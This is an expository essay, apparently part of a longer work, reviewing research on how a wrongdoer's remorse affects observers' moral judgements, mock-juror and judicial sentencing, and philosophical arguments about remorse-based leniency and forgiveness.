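Knowing that someone disapproves of their own behaviour can improve people's view of the person and worsen their view of the act. Schwartz and Inbar showed this with 16 everyday misdeeds, including speeding, gossiping and littering. Some participants read only that "Kyle occasionally litters". Others also read either that he believed littering was wrong or that he did not. All of them rated his behaviour and his character on seven-point scales. The table shows how the ratings differed from those of participants who read nothing about his beliefs.

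| Study | Participants | Wrongness if he thinks it is wrong | Character if he thinks it is wrong | Character if he thinks it is not wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 302 | +0.15 | +0.11 | −0.17 |
| Second | 391 | +0.15 | +0.36 | −0.22 |
| Third | 1,092 | +0.16 | +0.20 | −0.20 |

These effects were small but statistically significant, and they appeared in all three studies. Thinking that littering was fine did not make Kyle's littering seem more acceptable.

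Participants seem to have rated Kyle's character higher because of what they thought he really wanted. In the second study, participants thought that someone who disapproved of their own behaviour wished they didn't do it, and this statistically accounted for the higher character ratings. The reason for the higher wrongness ratings is less certain. Participants did not consistently come to see littering in general as worse, so Schwartz and Inbar suggest that people object when someone breaks his or her own moral standards.

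In the third study, participants first rated how acceptable the behaviour was in general. The less acceptable they found it, the more Kyle's disapproval of it improved their view of his character and the less it worsened their view of what he did. If this pattern extends to more serious wrongs, a thief who knows that stealing is wrong would seem a better person than one who doesn't, but their thefts would seem about equally wrong.

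But Kyle has a belief rather than a feeling, and he still litters. He is more like the buyer who feels remorse while buying a purebred puppy than a colleague who is sorry afterwards. A reader could therefore think better of the puppy buyer for having a conscience but worse of the purchase.

Kyle's bad conscience helps him, whereas Choi's chairman looked like a hypocrite for repeating a decision he had said he felt guilty about. One difference is that the chairman had told other people he felt guilty, so they could reasonably expect him to change. Participants learned what Kyle believed from the story, so he hadn't misled anyone. Schwartz and Inbar make a related point about research by Jordan and colleagues, in which people disliked hypocrites partly because condemning others in public gave a false impression of how the hypocrites themselves behaved.

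### Remorse as a clue to what happened

Remorse can also change what other people believe the wrongdoer intended. If your colleague looks horrified when you confront them, an onlooker might wonder whether they took the analysis by mistake, under pressure or against their better judgement. The onlooker may then rate the theft as less wrong because their beliefs about what happened have changed.

Some people who assess remorse professionally do make this inference. In the interviews that Greberman and Berryessa discuss, probation officers took remorse as a sign that a defendant was less responsible for the crime and had less intention of committing it. Some judges thought that hearing a defendant express remorse could help victims understand the intentions and reasons behind the harm.

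Schwartz and Inbar cite a 2009 experimental study by Ames and Johar in which it was unclear whether someone had done wrong deliberately. People blamed the person less if their face showed a negative emotion rather than a neutral or positive one.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could look like leniency. Suppose you think it equally likely that the colleague took the analysis carelessly or deliberately. You would rate a careless mistake 3 out of 7 for wrongness and deliberate theft 6, so your average rating is 4.5. Suppose also that 70 per cent of careless people would be visibly distressed, compared with 35 per cent of deliberate thieves. If the colleague is distressed, the chance that they were careless is

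0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.35) ≈ 67%

| What you see | Chance they were careless | Average wrongness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | 67% | 4.0 |
| No distress | 32% | 5.1 |

Distress makes a difference of about one point, although people still think deliberate theft is just as wrong. The difference would disappear if they had a signed confession that the theft was deliberate.

Changing your rating in this way is reasonable if your estimates are right. The same is true of blame, which also depends partly on what people think someone intended. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) found that people revising their moral impressions were biased towards positive changes, partly because information that suggested a new interpretation of an act led them to attribute it to outside causes. Remorse by itself doesn't supply an outside cause, but an onlooker may imagine one.

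People accept excuses more readily from some wrongdoers than from others. Kupfer and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Monroe and Malle in which Americans with strong political loyalties learned that a wrongdoer had acted by accident or for a good reason, such as self-defence. This information reduced blame less when the wrongdoer belonged to the other political side. People may discount a political opponent's excuse even more when they have to guess it from the opponent's distress.

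Onlookers can also infer intention from character. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment by Alicke in which people attributed a worse state of mind, such as greater recklessness, to a speeding driver who caused an accident if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. Remorse might make your colleague seem decent, and a decent person seems less likely to have stolen your work on purpose. Remorse would then first change how people see the person, and that would change how they rate the act.

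### Separating the explanations

To find out whether remorse changes people's beliefs about the act, researchers could vary both remorse and how much participants know about the act. Half the participants would read only that the colleague presented your analysis as their own. The other half would also read that the colleague knew it was yours, had time to ask you, was under no pressure and decided to take the credit. Within each half, some would read that the colleague felt remorse afterwards and others that the colleague did not.

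| What remorse changes | Wrongness when intention is unclear | Wrongness when intention is stated | View of character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about what happened | Falls | Stays the same | Improves mainly when intention is unclear |
| The view of the person alone | Stays the same | Stays the same | Improves in both cases |
| A general impression that affects every answer | Falls | Falls | Improves in both cases |

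If remorse made the colleague seem decent and therefore less likely to have acted intentionally, ratings of wrongness would fall only when intention was unclear, but ratings of character would improve whether or not it was clear. Separate groups should rate wrongness and character, as in Cushman's experiments, so that one answer doesn't influence the other. Researchers should also ask participants what they think the colleague intended, because some may suspect hidden pressure even when the text rules it out. A version that doesn't mention the colleague's reaction would show whether remorse improves judgments or its absence worsens them.

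The story about Jim partly meets this test. Jim keeps hitting and kicking Ron, so his remorse can hardly suggest that the attack was an accident, but it could still suggest that he lost control. Uhlmann and colleagues describe research in which people blamed wrongdoers less for impulsive acts because they assumed the wrongdoers did not really want those impulses. Jim's story encourages this reading because it mentions that his father was violent and that people with that background are often aggressive and impulsive as adults.

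Judgments of blame would be harder to interpret than judgments of wrongness, even in the full experiment. Uhlmann and colleagues describe a study by Woolfolk, Doris and Darley in which hijackers forced an airline passenger to kill another hostage. Participants held the passenger more responsible if he had wanted to kill the man anyway, although he had equally little choice either way. If onlookers similarly treat remorse as a sign that someone rejects what they did, they might blame a remorseful colleague less even when they are certain the colleague took your analysis on purpose.

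## Remorse and punishment by jurors and judges

People may blame a remorseful wrongdoer less and still want the same punishment. In court, remorse can also matter before anyone considers punishment, because a jury or judge must first decide whether the defendant committed the crime. To see how defendants' emotions affect both decisions, van Doorn and Kunst (2025), in *The ‘emotional defendant effect’*, reviewed 26 articles reporting 32 experiments. University students were the participants in 23 of the experiments and professionals in only two. Some of the experiments were about anger or about emotion in general. These are the results for remorse:

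| Decision | Experiments that varied remorse | Experiments with a reliable effect | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 5 | 3 | Towards guilty, but only in some circumstances |
| Sentence | 11 | 5 | Towards a lighter sentence, with one exception |

Remorse seems to count against some defendants before the verdict and to help some after it, but about half of the experiments found no reliable effect.

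### Remorse as an admission

Innocent people have no crime to feel remorse for, so jurors may take remorse as a sign of guilt. Van Doorn and Kunst describe two experiments on this that Niedermeier, Horowitz and Kerr published in 2001. In the first, 362 students listened to a trial about the distribution of blood contaminated with HIV. The defendant sounded either remorseful or cold and unsympathetic, and faced either a charge that the researchers considered fair (wilful neglect) or one they considered unfair (negligent homicide). When the charge was fair, students thought the remorseful defendant was guiltier than the cold one, both when they judged alone and after juries had discussed the case for up to 45 minutes. Remorse made no reliable difference when the charge was unfair, perhaps because jurors are reluctant to use an admission against someone who faces an excessive charge.

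In the second experiment, however, with 264 people, remorse made a male doctor seem guiltier if he was a medical director but less guilty if he was a junior doctor. In *Contrition in the Courtroom*, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2013) cite Niedermeier and colleagues as evidence that remorse can lead to conviction, yet in the same footnote they describe the jurors as more likely to convict remorseless defendants. The second experiment found both effects, which may explain the confusion.

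The effect of remorse on verdicts also depends on what the defendant says about the crime. In a 2009 experiment by Jehle and colleagues, 188 students watched a video of a defendant on trial for a killing. Showing remorse led to more guilty verdicts when he gave no explanation, but fewer when he denied the offence. A defendant who denies killing anyone but is visibly upset may seem to be grieving or frightened by the accusation rather than confessing.

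This may also explain why other experiments in the review found that defendants who showed little or no emotion seemed guiltier than emotional ones. An innocent defendant can feel distress but not remorse in the strict sense, and jurors who see a defendant cry have to guess which of the two they are seeing. The remaining two experiments on remorse and verdicts had little chance of finding an effect, because 95 per cent of participants in one and 89 per cent in the other thought the defendant was guilty.

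Lawyers also notice the admission in an apology. In *Apologies and Law*, an overview of the research, Robbennolt (2024) reports that injured people who receive an apology tend to lower the settlement they hope for, while lawyers whose clients receive one tend to raise it.

A simple calculation shows why a defendant might wait before showing remorse. Suppose that the chance of conviction is 50 per cent and the sentence would be 40 months. If remorse raises the chance of conviction to 60 per cent and cuts the sentence to 36 months, the average outcome changes from

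0.50 × 40 = 20 months to 0.60 × 36 = 21.6 months

Showing remorse at trial would then make the defendant worse off on average, although the same remorse after a conviction would shorten the sentence by four months. (These numbers are invented.) But waiting is also risky because, according to Rachlinski and colleagues, some courts consider remorse insincere if it appears only at sentencing, when the defendant has little left to lose.

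### Lighter sentences from mock jurors

After the verdict, an admission does much less harm. Even so, only five of the 11 experiments on remorse and sentencing found a reliable effect. In one of them (Rumsey, 1976), 96 students recommended between one and 25 years in prison for negligent homicide. They gave the remorseful defendant a shorter sentence, but the difference was no longer reliable after they discussed the case with each other. Real juries discuss their decisions, but most of the other experiments did not include this step.

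Lo and colleagues played recordings of a defendant to 124 students in Hong Kong. A remorseful tone of voice led to shorter sentences than a neutral tone, even when the words expressed no remorse. Remorseful words in a neutral tone did not shorten sentences.

In a related experiment on guilt, Leys and colleagues told 99 students about a robber who either did or did not feel guilty. Students wanted a milder penalty for the guilty-feeling robber, partly because they attributed the robbery to his circumstances and partly because they thought he was a warmer person. The previous section discussed both of these routes, beliefs about the act and beliefs about character. Asking some of the students to ignore what they had read about the robber's emotions did not reliably change the effect.

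The experiment about Jim, who knocked a man down and kept kicking him, is also one of the five. Compared with showing no remorse, looking upset or apologizing affected his sentence most, and paying the victim's medical bills affected it less. In the burglary study, by contrast, repayment had more effect than an apology, perhaps because it benefits victims but not jurors.

None of the five experiments on sentencing for rape or sexual assault found that the defendant's emotions affected the sentence. In one of them, the Proeve and Howells study described earlier, students generally judged a sex offender more harshly if he showed no emotion, but they did not give him a reliably different sentence. A change in how people judge an offender therefore need not change the punishment.

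The experiments that found no effect are weak evidence that remorse makes no difference, because nearly all of them were small. Of the 11 experiments on remorse and sentencing, only the one about Jim had at least 50 people in each condition. An experiment with two groups of 40 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.63 standard deviations.

Reviewers also disagree about what some of these experiments found. Rachlinski and colleagues cite the study by Jehle and colleagues and one by Kleinke and colleagues about a rapist as showing that remorse leads to lighter sentences. Van Doorn and Kunst list both as showing no significant effect. They apply the usual threshold for statistical significance strictly and note that some researchers treat results just short of it as significant, which may explain the disagreement.

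### When words and behaviour differ

The exception in the table comes from Corwin and colleagues (2012), who varied a defendant's words and behaviour separately in *Defendant Remorse, Need for Affect, and Juror Sentencing Decisions*. They filmed an actor playing a man who had killed a shop attendant during a robbery and was awaiting a sentence of either death or life in prison without parole. In one version of his statement, he apologised for the death and the pain he had caused. In the other, he apologised only to his own family and regretted the opportunities he had missed. While the judge instructed the jury, he either cried and hung his head or smiled, looked around and passed notes to his lawyer. The analysis covered 184 students, who each saw one of the four combinations.

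Students rated the man as more remorseful if he cried and hung his head (4.00 out of 5) than if he did not (3.34). What he said did not reliably affect the rating.

The sentences did not follow the same pattern. Crying had no reliable effect on them. Of the students who heard the fuller apology, 75.0 per cent chose life in prison, compared with 79.8 per cent of those who heard the self-centred one, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups of about 90. But students were more lenient when the man's words and behaviour did not match than when they did, so a man who apologised fully and cried was sentenced more harshly than one who did only one of these things.

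Corwin and colleagues suggest that the students thought he was faking. If so, they should have rated him as less remorseful when he both apologised fully and cried, but the ratings show no sign of this. They also suggest that the students believed him but thought the murder was too serious for remorse to matter. This fits the ratings better, but it doesn't explain why a mismatch would help him. The result is odd enough that someone should repeat the study before lawyers use it to advise a client.

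### Apologies to judges

In the United States, judges impose nearly all criminal sentences outside capital cases, and they hear far more apologies than students do. Rachlinski and colleagues gave written cases to 996 judges, most of them American, at conferences and training events, and randomly assigned each judge a version with or without an apology. The table includes the judges who answered.

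| Case | Judges | Decision | No apology | Apology | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury from a faulty saw | 122 federal judges | Average settlement | $343,400 | $474,100 | No |
| Fall at a barbecue | 85 Florida judges | Average settlement | $247,700 | $230,900 | No |
| Unpaid holiday debt | 111 bankruptcy judges | Unwillingness to cancel the debt (1 to 6) | 4.50 | 4.46 | No |
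| Speeding | 102 administrative judges | Average fine | $173 | $246 | Yes, higher |
| Threat to kill a judge | 310 judges from four groups | Average sentence | 1.92 years | 1.53 years | Yes, lower |
| Street robbery | 241 Minnesota judges | Average sentence | 33.4 months | 31.7 months | Yes, lower |

In the first case, a man had lost two fingers to a faulty saw, and the head of the company that made it apologised and took full responsibility. The company had already admitted liability, so the apology conceded nothing further in law. Lawyers who read the case expected the apology to lower the judges' award from an average of $361,900 to $296,400, although this difference was not reliable either. In the barbecue case, a drunken guest had kicked a chair away as his host sat down. The apology made no reliable difference, whether he had done it carelessly or as a prank.

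The bankrupt man had taken a holiday in Cancún against his new employer's wishes, spent $2,976 on a credit card and lost his job. His apology was less complete than the others because he said he was sorry and had done wrong but promised nothing for the future.

An apology clearly backfired only in the speeding case. The driver, Debbie, had gone 17 miles an hour over the limit in a stretch of roadworks. When she said she was very sorry, was entirely to blame and would not do it again, her average fine was 42 per cent higher than when she did not apologise. Rachlinski and colleagues think that the judges found her insincere. But the police officer had admitted that the signs were confusing, and Debbie may have given up a good excuse by taking all the blame.

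The researchers designed the threat case to give an apology the best chance of reducing the sentence. The victim was a colleague and friend of the sentencing judges, and the defendant had sent him a photograph of the victim's family with a death threat written on it. Apologising shortened the average sentence by 20 per cent. It fell from 2.89 to 2.16 years among Ohio judges and from 1.43 to 1.04 years among Canadian judges. Among federal judges it rose slightly, from 1.33 to 1.52 years, but there were only 34 of them, too few to show whether they really responded differently.

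The robbery case was more typical. A man had grabbed a woman's bag as she walked home, and she hit her head when she fell. An apology shortened the average sentence by 1.7 months, or 5 per cent. Minnesota's guidelines recommended 33 months, within a range of 29 to 39, which limited how far the sentence could fall. Most of the judges chose 33.

When the victim made no statement in court, 38 per cent of judges gave a sentence below 33 months after an apology, compared with 17 per cent without one. When she demanded an apology, receiving one hardly changed that share, but it reduced the share of judges who went above 33 months from 32 to 18 per cent. Judges may give some credit for an apology that nobody requested, but treat a demanded one mainly as a reason not to penalize the defendant for refusing. This interpretation is tentative because the apology's effect on the average sentence did not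 differ reliably between the two situations.

Ordinary people appear to be much more responsive to apologies. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Paul Robinson and colleagues in which members of the public cut their recommended sentences for six offences by 30 to 61 per cent when the offender apologised, depending on what else the offender had done to show remorse.

### Why judges might resist

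Rachlinski and colleagues suggest several reasons why apologies may have little effect on judges. Judges are not the victims, so they may feel no anger for an apology to calm, especially in a civil case where the only question is how much to award for an injury. In criminal cases, judges represent the community the offender has wronged, which could be why apologies had more effect there. Judges may also have trouble empathising with defendants whose lives are unlike their own, or may have heard so many self-interested apologies that they discount them all.

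The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. The apologies also differed in content. Only those in the two criminal cases combined remorse, acceptance of responsibility, an explanation of what had happened and a promise that it would not happen again. The judges read the apologies, so they could not see a face or hear a voice, which seem to matter a good deal to mock jurors.

A second study of bankruptcy judges suggests that an apology can improve a judge's opinion of someone without much affecting the decision. In Robbennolt and Lawless's *Bankrupt Apologies* (2013), judges considered a married couple's plan to repay their debts. They viewed the couple more favourably if the couple had apologised, and these views affected whether they approved the plan. According to Rachlinski and colleagues, 41 per cent approved it with an apology and 34 per cent without one, but the difference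 was not statistically significant.

Averages may also hide judges who respond to remorse in opposite ways. In *So You're Sorry?*, Zhong, Baranoski and colleagues (2014) interviewed 23 criminal judges in Connecticut. Some considered remorse central to their decisions, while others considered it irrelevant. They also disagreed about whether making eye contact or avoiding it was a sign of remorse. One said that judges who believe they can tell from the bench whether someone is remorseful show "the height of arrogance", but others were sure they could spot fake remorse.

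They also disagreed about when remorse matters most. Some gave it more weight in serious cases, while others thought it mattered more in minor ones, where it could make the difference between prison and probation. Some considered it especially relevant to property crimes because the offender can repay the victim, but others did not regard payment as proof of remorse. They agreed that for crimes such as murder and rape, the seriousness of the offence took priority and remorse had no impact.

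The researchers recruited judges partly through other judges, so the sample may not represent even Connecticut's judges. But if judges elsewhere are as divided, the same apology could shorten a sentence with one judge and have no effect with another, and the average effect in an experiment would be small.

### Sentencing rules

In England and Wales, remorse is a mitigating factor, meaning that it can reduce a sentence without making the offence any less wrong. Under Sentencing Council (2019) guidance, revised on 1 April 2024, courts must be satisfied that the remorse is genuine, and an offender simply saying so may not be enough. Any reduction for remorse is separate from the reduction for pleading guilty. The guidance also cautions that factors such as nerves, a mental disorder or limited English can affect how an offender comes across.

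Under sentencing guidance, courts should never treat a lack of remorse as an aggravating factor (a reason for a heavier sentence). *How remorse alone can sometimes change the past* (Canton, 2018) mentions a case from before this guidance took effect, in which the judge called the defendant's lack of remorse and attempt to blame others "an aggravating feature".

The rule against adding time for lack of remorse does not stop remorseless offenders from serving longer than remorseful ones. Suppose that two burglars would each get 12 months before the judge considers remorse, and that the judge takes two months off for the one who is sorry. The other burglar serves two months more, but the judge has followed the rule. A judge who started at 10 months and added two for the lack of remorse would reach the same sentences but break the rule. The rule therefore limits judges only if something other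 than the offender's remorse determines the starting sentence.

American federal sentencing guidelines reward "acceptance of responsibility" instead. They assign each offence a level, and a higher level means a longer recommended sentence. In the threat case, moving up six levels raised the recommended range from 10–16 months to 27–33 months. In the 2012 edition that Rachlinski and colleagues cite, a defendant who clearly accepts responsibility moves down two levels. An apology can help show acceptance of responsibility, but the legal scholar Michael O'Hear argued in 1997 that the reduction really rewards guilty pleas. Canadian law also requires judges to consider whether an offender has accepted responsibility and acknowledged the harm.

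### What court records can show

Judges in England and Wales often cite remorse as a reason for reducing a sentence. Canton reports that in a survey of the Crown Court, which handles the more serious criminal cases, remorse was the most common mitigating factor, mentioned in more than 20 per cent of all cases. The Sentencing Council's *Crown Court Sentencing Survey* (2012) also found that judges recorded genuine remorse more often than any other mitigating factor in the largest group of offences, which covers theft, dishonesty, burglary and fraud. These figures are old, as the survey's final results (2015) cover 2014.

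Defendants probably claim remorse more often than judges credit it. *The role of character based personal mitigation in sentencing* (Belton and Dhami, 2024) describes a 1981 study by Shapland in which apology or remorse came up in around half of 126 speeches asking a court for leniency. The gap between that half and the fifth of cases in which judges credited remorse is only a rough indication, because the two figures come from different decades and samples.

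Even a modest reduction can matter a great deal in cases near the border between prison and a lesser penalty. Jacobson and Hough watched Crown Court sentencing and interviewed judges for *Mitigation*, and concluded that personal factors can decide whether an offender goes to prison or gets a community penalty. A study that measures only the length of prison sentences would miss this effect.

Guilty pleas are the main difficulty in estimating the effect of remorse by comparing the sentences of offenders whose judges recorded it with those of other offenders. Pleading guilty earns its own reduction, and judges may also treat it as evidence of remorse. One of the Connecticut judges said that a straight guilty plea "is the best way to indicate remorse". In an early release from the survey, the Sentencing Council reported that 87 per cent of forms recorded a guilty plea.

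Suppose remorse has no effect on sentences. Of 1,000 offenders, 870 plead guilty and get 8 months each, while the other 130 get 12 months each. Judges record remorse for 220 of those who plead guilty and for nobody else.

| Offenders | Number | Average sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge recorded remorse | 220 | 8.0 months |
| Judge did not record remorse | 780 | 8.7 months |

The remorseful offenders appear to get about three weeks less, but the whole difference comes from their pleas. Comparing only offenders who pleaded guilty would remove the difference in this example. It might not in real records, because the reduction for a guilty plea depends on when the offender pleads. Offenders who admit the crime at the police station may both get a larger reduction and seem more remorseful than those who plead guilty only on the day of the trial.

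Remorseful offenders may also be more likely to have a clean record, a steady job or a better lawyer, and court records may not cover all of these. Another problem is that the survey form asked judges which factors they had taken into account. A judge who thought an offender was sorry but gave no credit for it might leave the remorse box blank, and one who had already decided to be lenient might tick it to explain why. Experiments avoid these problems, so the small effects that Rachlinski and colleagues found deserve more weight than a larger difference in court records would.

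### Jurors who choose between life and death

In American capital cases, jurors who have convicted someone of murder may also have to choose between death and life in prison. Eisenberg, Garvey and Wells (1998) studied interviews with jurors from such cases. According to Rachlinski and colleagues, jurors who believed the defendant was remorseful were less likely to vote for death. Remorse played a larger part than how heinous they thought the crime was, and only how dangerous they thought the defendant was predicted the sentence better. The Connecticut judges, by contrast, said remorse had no impact in murder cases.

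These jurors had made real decisions, which is a great advantage over studies in which students watch a five-minute video. But the researchers interviewed them afterwards, so their decision may have affected how much remorse they remembered, as may also happen when victims recall an offence. Remorseful defendants may also have committed less brutal murders or had lawyers who presented them better.

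An experiment by Tallon and colleagues, described in a review by van Doorn and Kunst, avoids some of these problems. One hundred members of the public who would have been eligible to serve on a capital jury watched a murderer apologise, either in a sorrowful voice with sobs or in a flat tone. Those who saw the emotional apology thought better of him, and thinking better of him was linked to a lower chance of choosing the death penalty. The review does not directly compare how many people chose death after each apology, so it is unclear how much the sobbing changed the sentences overall.

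### Remorse and reoffending

Several of the Connecticut judges gave weight to remorse because they thought remorseful offenders were less likely to commit another crime. Mock jurors often make the same assumption. Legal scholars disagree about whether it is true. Bagaric and Amarasekara, whom Zhong and colleagues cite, say that no empirical evidence links remorse to less reoffending. Rachlinski and colleagues, however, cite a 2003 article in which Strang and Sherman report that offenders who express remorse and a genuine desire for reconciliation are more likely to stop offending. They also cite Etienne and Robbennolt, who note in a 2007 article that offenders who apologise to their victims reoffend less.

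Strang and Sherman were writing about restorative justice, which often brings offenders and victims together to discuss the harm. Offenders who agree to meet their victims and try to make peace may already want to change, and their remorse could be a sign of that wish rather than the reason they stay out of trouble. The finding also may not apply to remorse in court, where nearly every convicted defendant has a reason to look sorry.

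Sincere remorse does not guarantee good behaviour either. One of the Connecticut judges called it a "weak counterbalance" to the outside pressures, perhaps addiction or lack of money, that push people back towards crime.

To find out whether remorse in court predicts reoffending, researchers could have observers rate defendants' remorse before sentencing, then follow those with similar crimes and criminal records for several years. They would also have to account for the sentences. If judges give remorseful offenders probation and send the others to prison, the two groups could reoffend at different rates because of their sentences, even if remorse made no difference.

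## Whether remorse ought to soften judgement

Some judges go easier on remorseful offenders because they expect them to behave better in future, but the evidence for that is thin. Remorse might also justify a lighter sentence whatever the offender does next. Many people seem to think it sometimes does. In a survey in England and Wales cited by Maslen, 21 per cent of people said remorse should lead to a more lenient sentence in all or most cases, and another 56 per cent said it should in some cases. Bagaric and Amarasekara, however, argue that remorse is irrelevant to sentencing on all the main theories of punishment.

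### An argument for a lighter sentence

Maslen's thesis tries to answer such critics without assuming that leniency has good effects. Its central argument has four steps:

1. To censure offenders, or formally blame them, is to seek their recognition that they did wrong.
2. Remorse is that recognition.
3. To censure remorseful offenders as if they felt no remorse is to ignore their answer.
4. Remorse therefore reduces the censure that is due, and with it the punishment that conveys the censure.

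This view of censure comes largely from the philosopher Antony Duff, who sees punishment as a way of communicating with offenders. Communicating, unlike merely expressing anger, requires someone who can understand your reasons and respond to them. Duff thinks the law should try to persuade offenders to recognise and repent what they did, and that it owes this to them and to their victims whether or not doing so prevents crime. Dill and Darwall's accountability account is similar, but it describes what people want when they condemn a wrong, whereas Duff's describes what a court should aim at.

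Remorse is the response that censure is meant to elicit, because remorseful offenders see with pain that they did wrong and condemn themselves for it. The High Court judge Cheema-Grubb (2017) adopted Maslen's definition of remorse in a talk on the subject, *Annual Borderlands Lecture*. An offender who instead lists their work for charity does not address the wrong, and one who says "I know it was wrong, but I don't care" addresses it but gives the court more to criticise.

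To show what is wrong with ignoring the offender's answer, Maslen imagines a judge telling a remorseless offender that he did something very bad, that he hurt a lot of people and that he must see this. Another offender then tells the judge that he has done something terrible, can't stop thinking about the people he hurt and wants to make up for it. If the judge replies with the same speech, the judge seems not to have heard him. A better reply would agree that the act was terrible and that the offender is right to want to make amends. For Maslen, an offender could also answer by writing to the victim, paying for the damage or getting help with their temper, and the court could answer through the sentence, so sentencing doesn't have to be a real conversation.

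Tudor (2008), in *Why Should Remorse be a Mitigating Factor in Sentencing?*, compares four reasons for leniency: remorse might make punishment redundant, the prospect of leniency might encourage remorse, remorse might deserve a reward, or courts might simply need to recognise it. Tudor finds the last the most persuasive.

### Whether the argument works

An obvious objection to leniency for remorse is that punishment responds to a past act, which remorse cannot change. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy adds that such leniency would mean sentencing people for their character instead of their offence.

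Maslen agrees that remorse does not make the offence less serious or the offender less responsible for it. The legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen had suggested that repentance can redraw the boundaries of a person so that the wrong falls outside them, much as a country stops being responsible for a polluted site when a border change puts it in another country. Maslen replies that a country that had laid landmines near its border would still be responsible for them after the border moved. The offender's improved attitudes would not justify a lighter sentence either, because attitudes can change from day to day and a deserved sentence can't change with them.

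Maslen separates how blameworthy someone is from how much other people should blame them. A person who forgives stops blaming the wrongdoer without deciding that they were less blameworthy. Maslen also describes a mother who gently asks her daughter, months after the daughter mugged someone, how she could have done such a thing. The question assumes that the daughter is responsible, but it isn't cruel. If the daughter has repented, it would be cruel to keep berating her. So a court could hold that the crime was as serious as ever and still respond to it differently because of what the offender has since come to see. This answers the objection that later remorse can't change how blameworthy the offender was, but it doesn't yet show that the response should be a shorter sentence.

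A court would also have to know which offenders were remorseful. Maslen sets this problem aside, arguing that we should settle whether remorse matters before we worry about how to detect it. One English judge took a similar attitude in an interview, saying it was better to be conned occasionally than to reject the plea of someone who had really reformed. But the two questions are hard to separate, because the argument justifies leniency for remorseful offenders, and a court that cannot recognise remorse will give that leniency to anyone who displays it. If nearly every offender puts on a display, as in the earlier calculation, the policy will mostly lengthen the sentences of the few who don't, including some who are sorry. Murphy also worries that people may offend more readily once they know saying sorry reduces the penalty.

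Articulate offenders have an advantage even if nobody is faking remorse. Maslen finds it difficult to answer the objection that some offenders cannot understand censure or take part in a dialogue, but replies that a court should not communicate worse with everyone because some people cannot follow. This answers the concern about communication but not the one about punishment, since an offender who can explain their remorse also leaves prison earlier than one who is equally sorry but can't explain it.

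The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee objects that a dialogue needs willing participants with equal standing, and offenders facing sentence have little choice and much less power than the judge. Maslen answers that "dialogue" here describes an attitude of attention to the other person, and that courts could become more attentive even if they are not very attentive now. A court that asks offenders for a particular answer could also come to reward them for agreeing with it. Field and Tata (2023), in *Locating the ideal defendant*, argue that when defendants publicly accept their punishment as legitimate, they reassure the people who run the courts that routine coercion is not unjust.

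The step from less censure to less punishment is the hardest to defend. Prison both conveys blame and takes away a person's liberty, and a judge could speak more gently to a remorseful offender while imposing the usual sentence. Maslen replies that changing the tone is not enough, because Duff and the penal theorist Andreas von Hirsch both think the sentence itself conveys the censure. But neither of their theories leads easily to leniency. Von Hirsch thinks the hardship of punishment also gives people a practical reason not to offend, and one offender's remorse does not make that reason less necessary. Duff thinks punishment also gives offenders a way to express repentance, so a remorseful offender still has a use for it. Tudor lists Duff among the critics of leniency for remorse, although Maslen's argument begins with Duff's view of censure.

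Von Hirsch and his co-author Andrew Ashworth do support shorter sentences for some offenders because of how censure relates to reflection. For example, a person caught many years after the crime may no longer be able to reflect on it properly. Maslen finds it strange to be lenient towards someone who can't reflect but not towards someone who already has. Von Hirsch and Ashworth would also reduce the sentence of an offender who voluntarily compensates the victim, but they consider the case for leniency much weaker when the offender feels remorse and does nothing about it. Maslen thinks this puts too much weight on the payment, since an offender might pay only to make the victim leave them alone. This is a good argument against Von Hirsch and Ashworth's position, but someone who rejects leniency in all these cases can ignore it.

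The example of the two offenders also gives Maslen too little support. The attentive judge says something different to the remorseful offender, but still calls the act terrible. A prison sentence is a much cruder message, because a judge can make it longer or shorter but can't use it to tell the offender "you are right about what you did". Maslen therefore needs a further reason to think that judges should respond to remorse with less punishment, rather than with the same punishment and different words.

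That difficulty grows because a sentence also sends a message to the victim and the public, who might take a shorter one to mean that the crime was not very serious. Maslen replies that judges can explain the reduction when they pass sentence. The public often hears only the number of years, but if that were a reason to ignore remorse, it would also be a reason to ignore every other factor unrelated to the seriousness of the crime. But if judges can assure the public that the crime was no less serious, they should also be able to assure the offender that the court has noticed their remorse. The argument makes a strong case for changing what judges say to remorseful offenders, but a weaker one for shortening their sentences.

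### Kolnai's puzzle about forgiveness

Forgiveness is a separate question from the penalty, and it raises its own problem. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai described it in 1973, writing that forgiveness is "either unjustified or pointless" (quoted in *Forgiving the Unrepentant*). If a colleague who stole your analysis has not repented, forgiving them looks like condoning the theft and accepting their low opinion of you. If they have repented and completely rejected what they did, there seems to be nothing left to forgive.

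Jeffrie Murphy argues that wronging someone also insults them, because it implies that they don't count for much. A wrongdoer who repents shows that they no longer mean the insult, so the victim can give up their resentment without accepting it. The act was still wrong, so there is still something to forgive. Murphy thinks that people who forgive too readily, before the wrongdoer has withdrawn the insult, may lack self-respect.

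Hieronymi (2001), in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, sets a stricter test. Forgiveness has to involve a change in how you see things, so taking a pill that removed your resentment would not count. Yet three of your judgements must stay the same: the act was seriously wrong, the wrongdoer is someone you can expect to behave better, and you are someone people ought not to treat this way. You can easily drop any of these by accident. If you tell yourself that people borrow analyses all the time, you have stopped taking the wrong seriously. If you decide you can't expect any better of this colleague, you have lowered your opinion of them. If you think your own record is too poor for you to complain, you have given up your claim to better treatment.

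Hieronymi regards resentment as a protest. On her view, as *Deserved Guilt and Blameworthiness over Time* (Carlsson, 2022) explains it, the colleague who stole from you in effect claimed that it is acceptable to treat you like this, and that claim remains a threat until someone answers it. When the colleague sincerely apologises, they withdraw the claim. Your protest then has no target, although your other three judgements are still true. This distinction between what repentance changes and what it leaves alone solves Kolnai's puzzle.

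Hieronymi also criticises the philosopher David Novitz, who thought that victims forgive when they understand the wrongdoer's point of view well enough to feel lasting pity or compassion. Hieronymi objects that Novitz describes something that pushes resentment out without showing that the resentment is no longer justified. The experiments described earlier suggest that empathy does make people more forgiving. On this view, such experiments may explain why victims stop feeling resentful, but they do not show whether victims have a good reason to stop.

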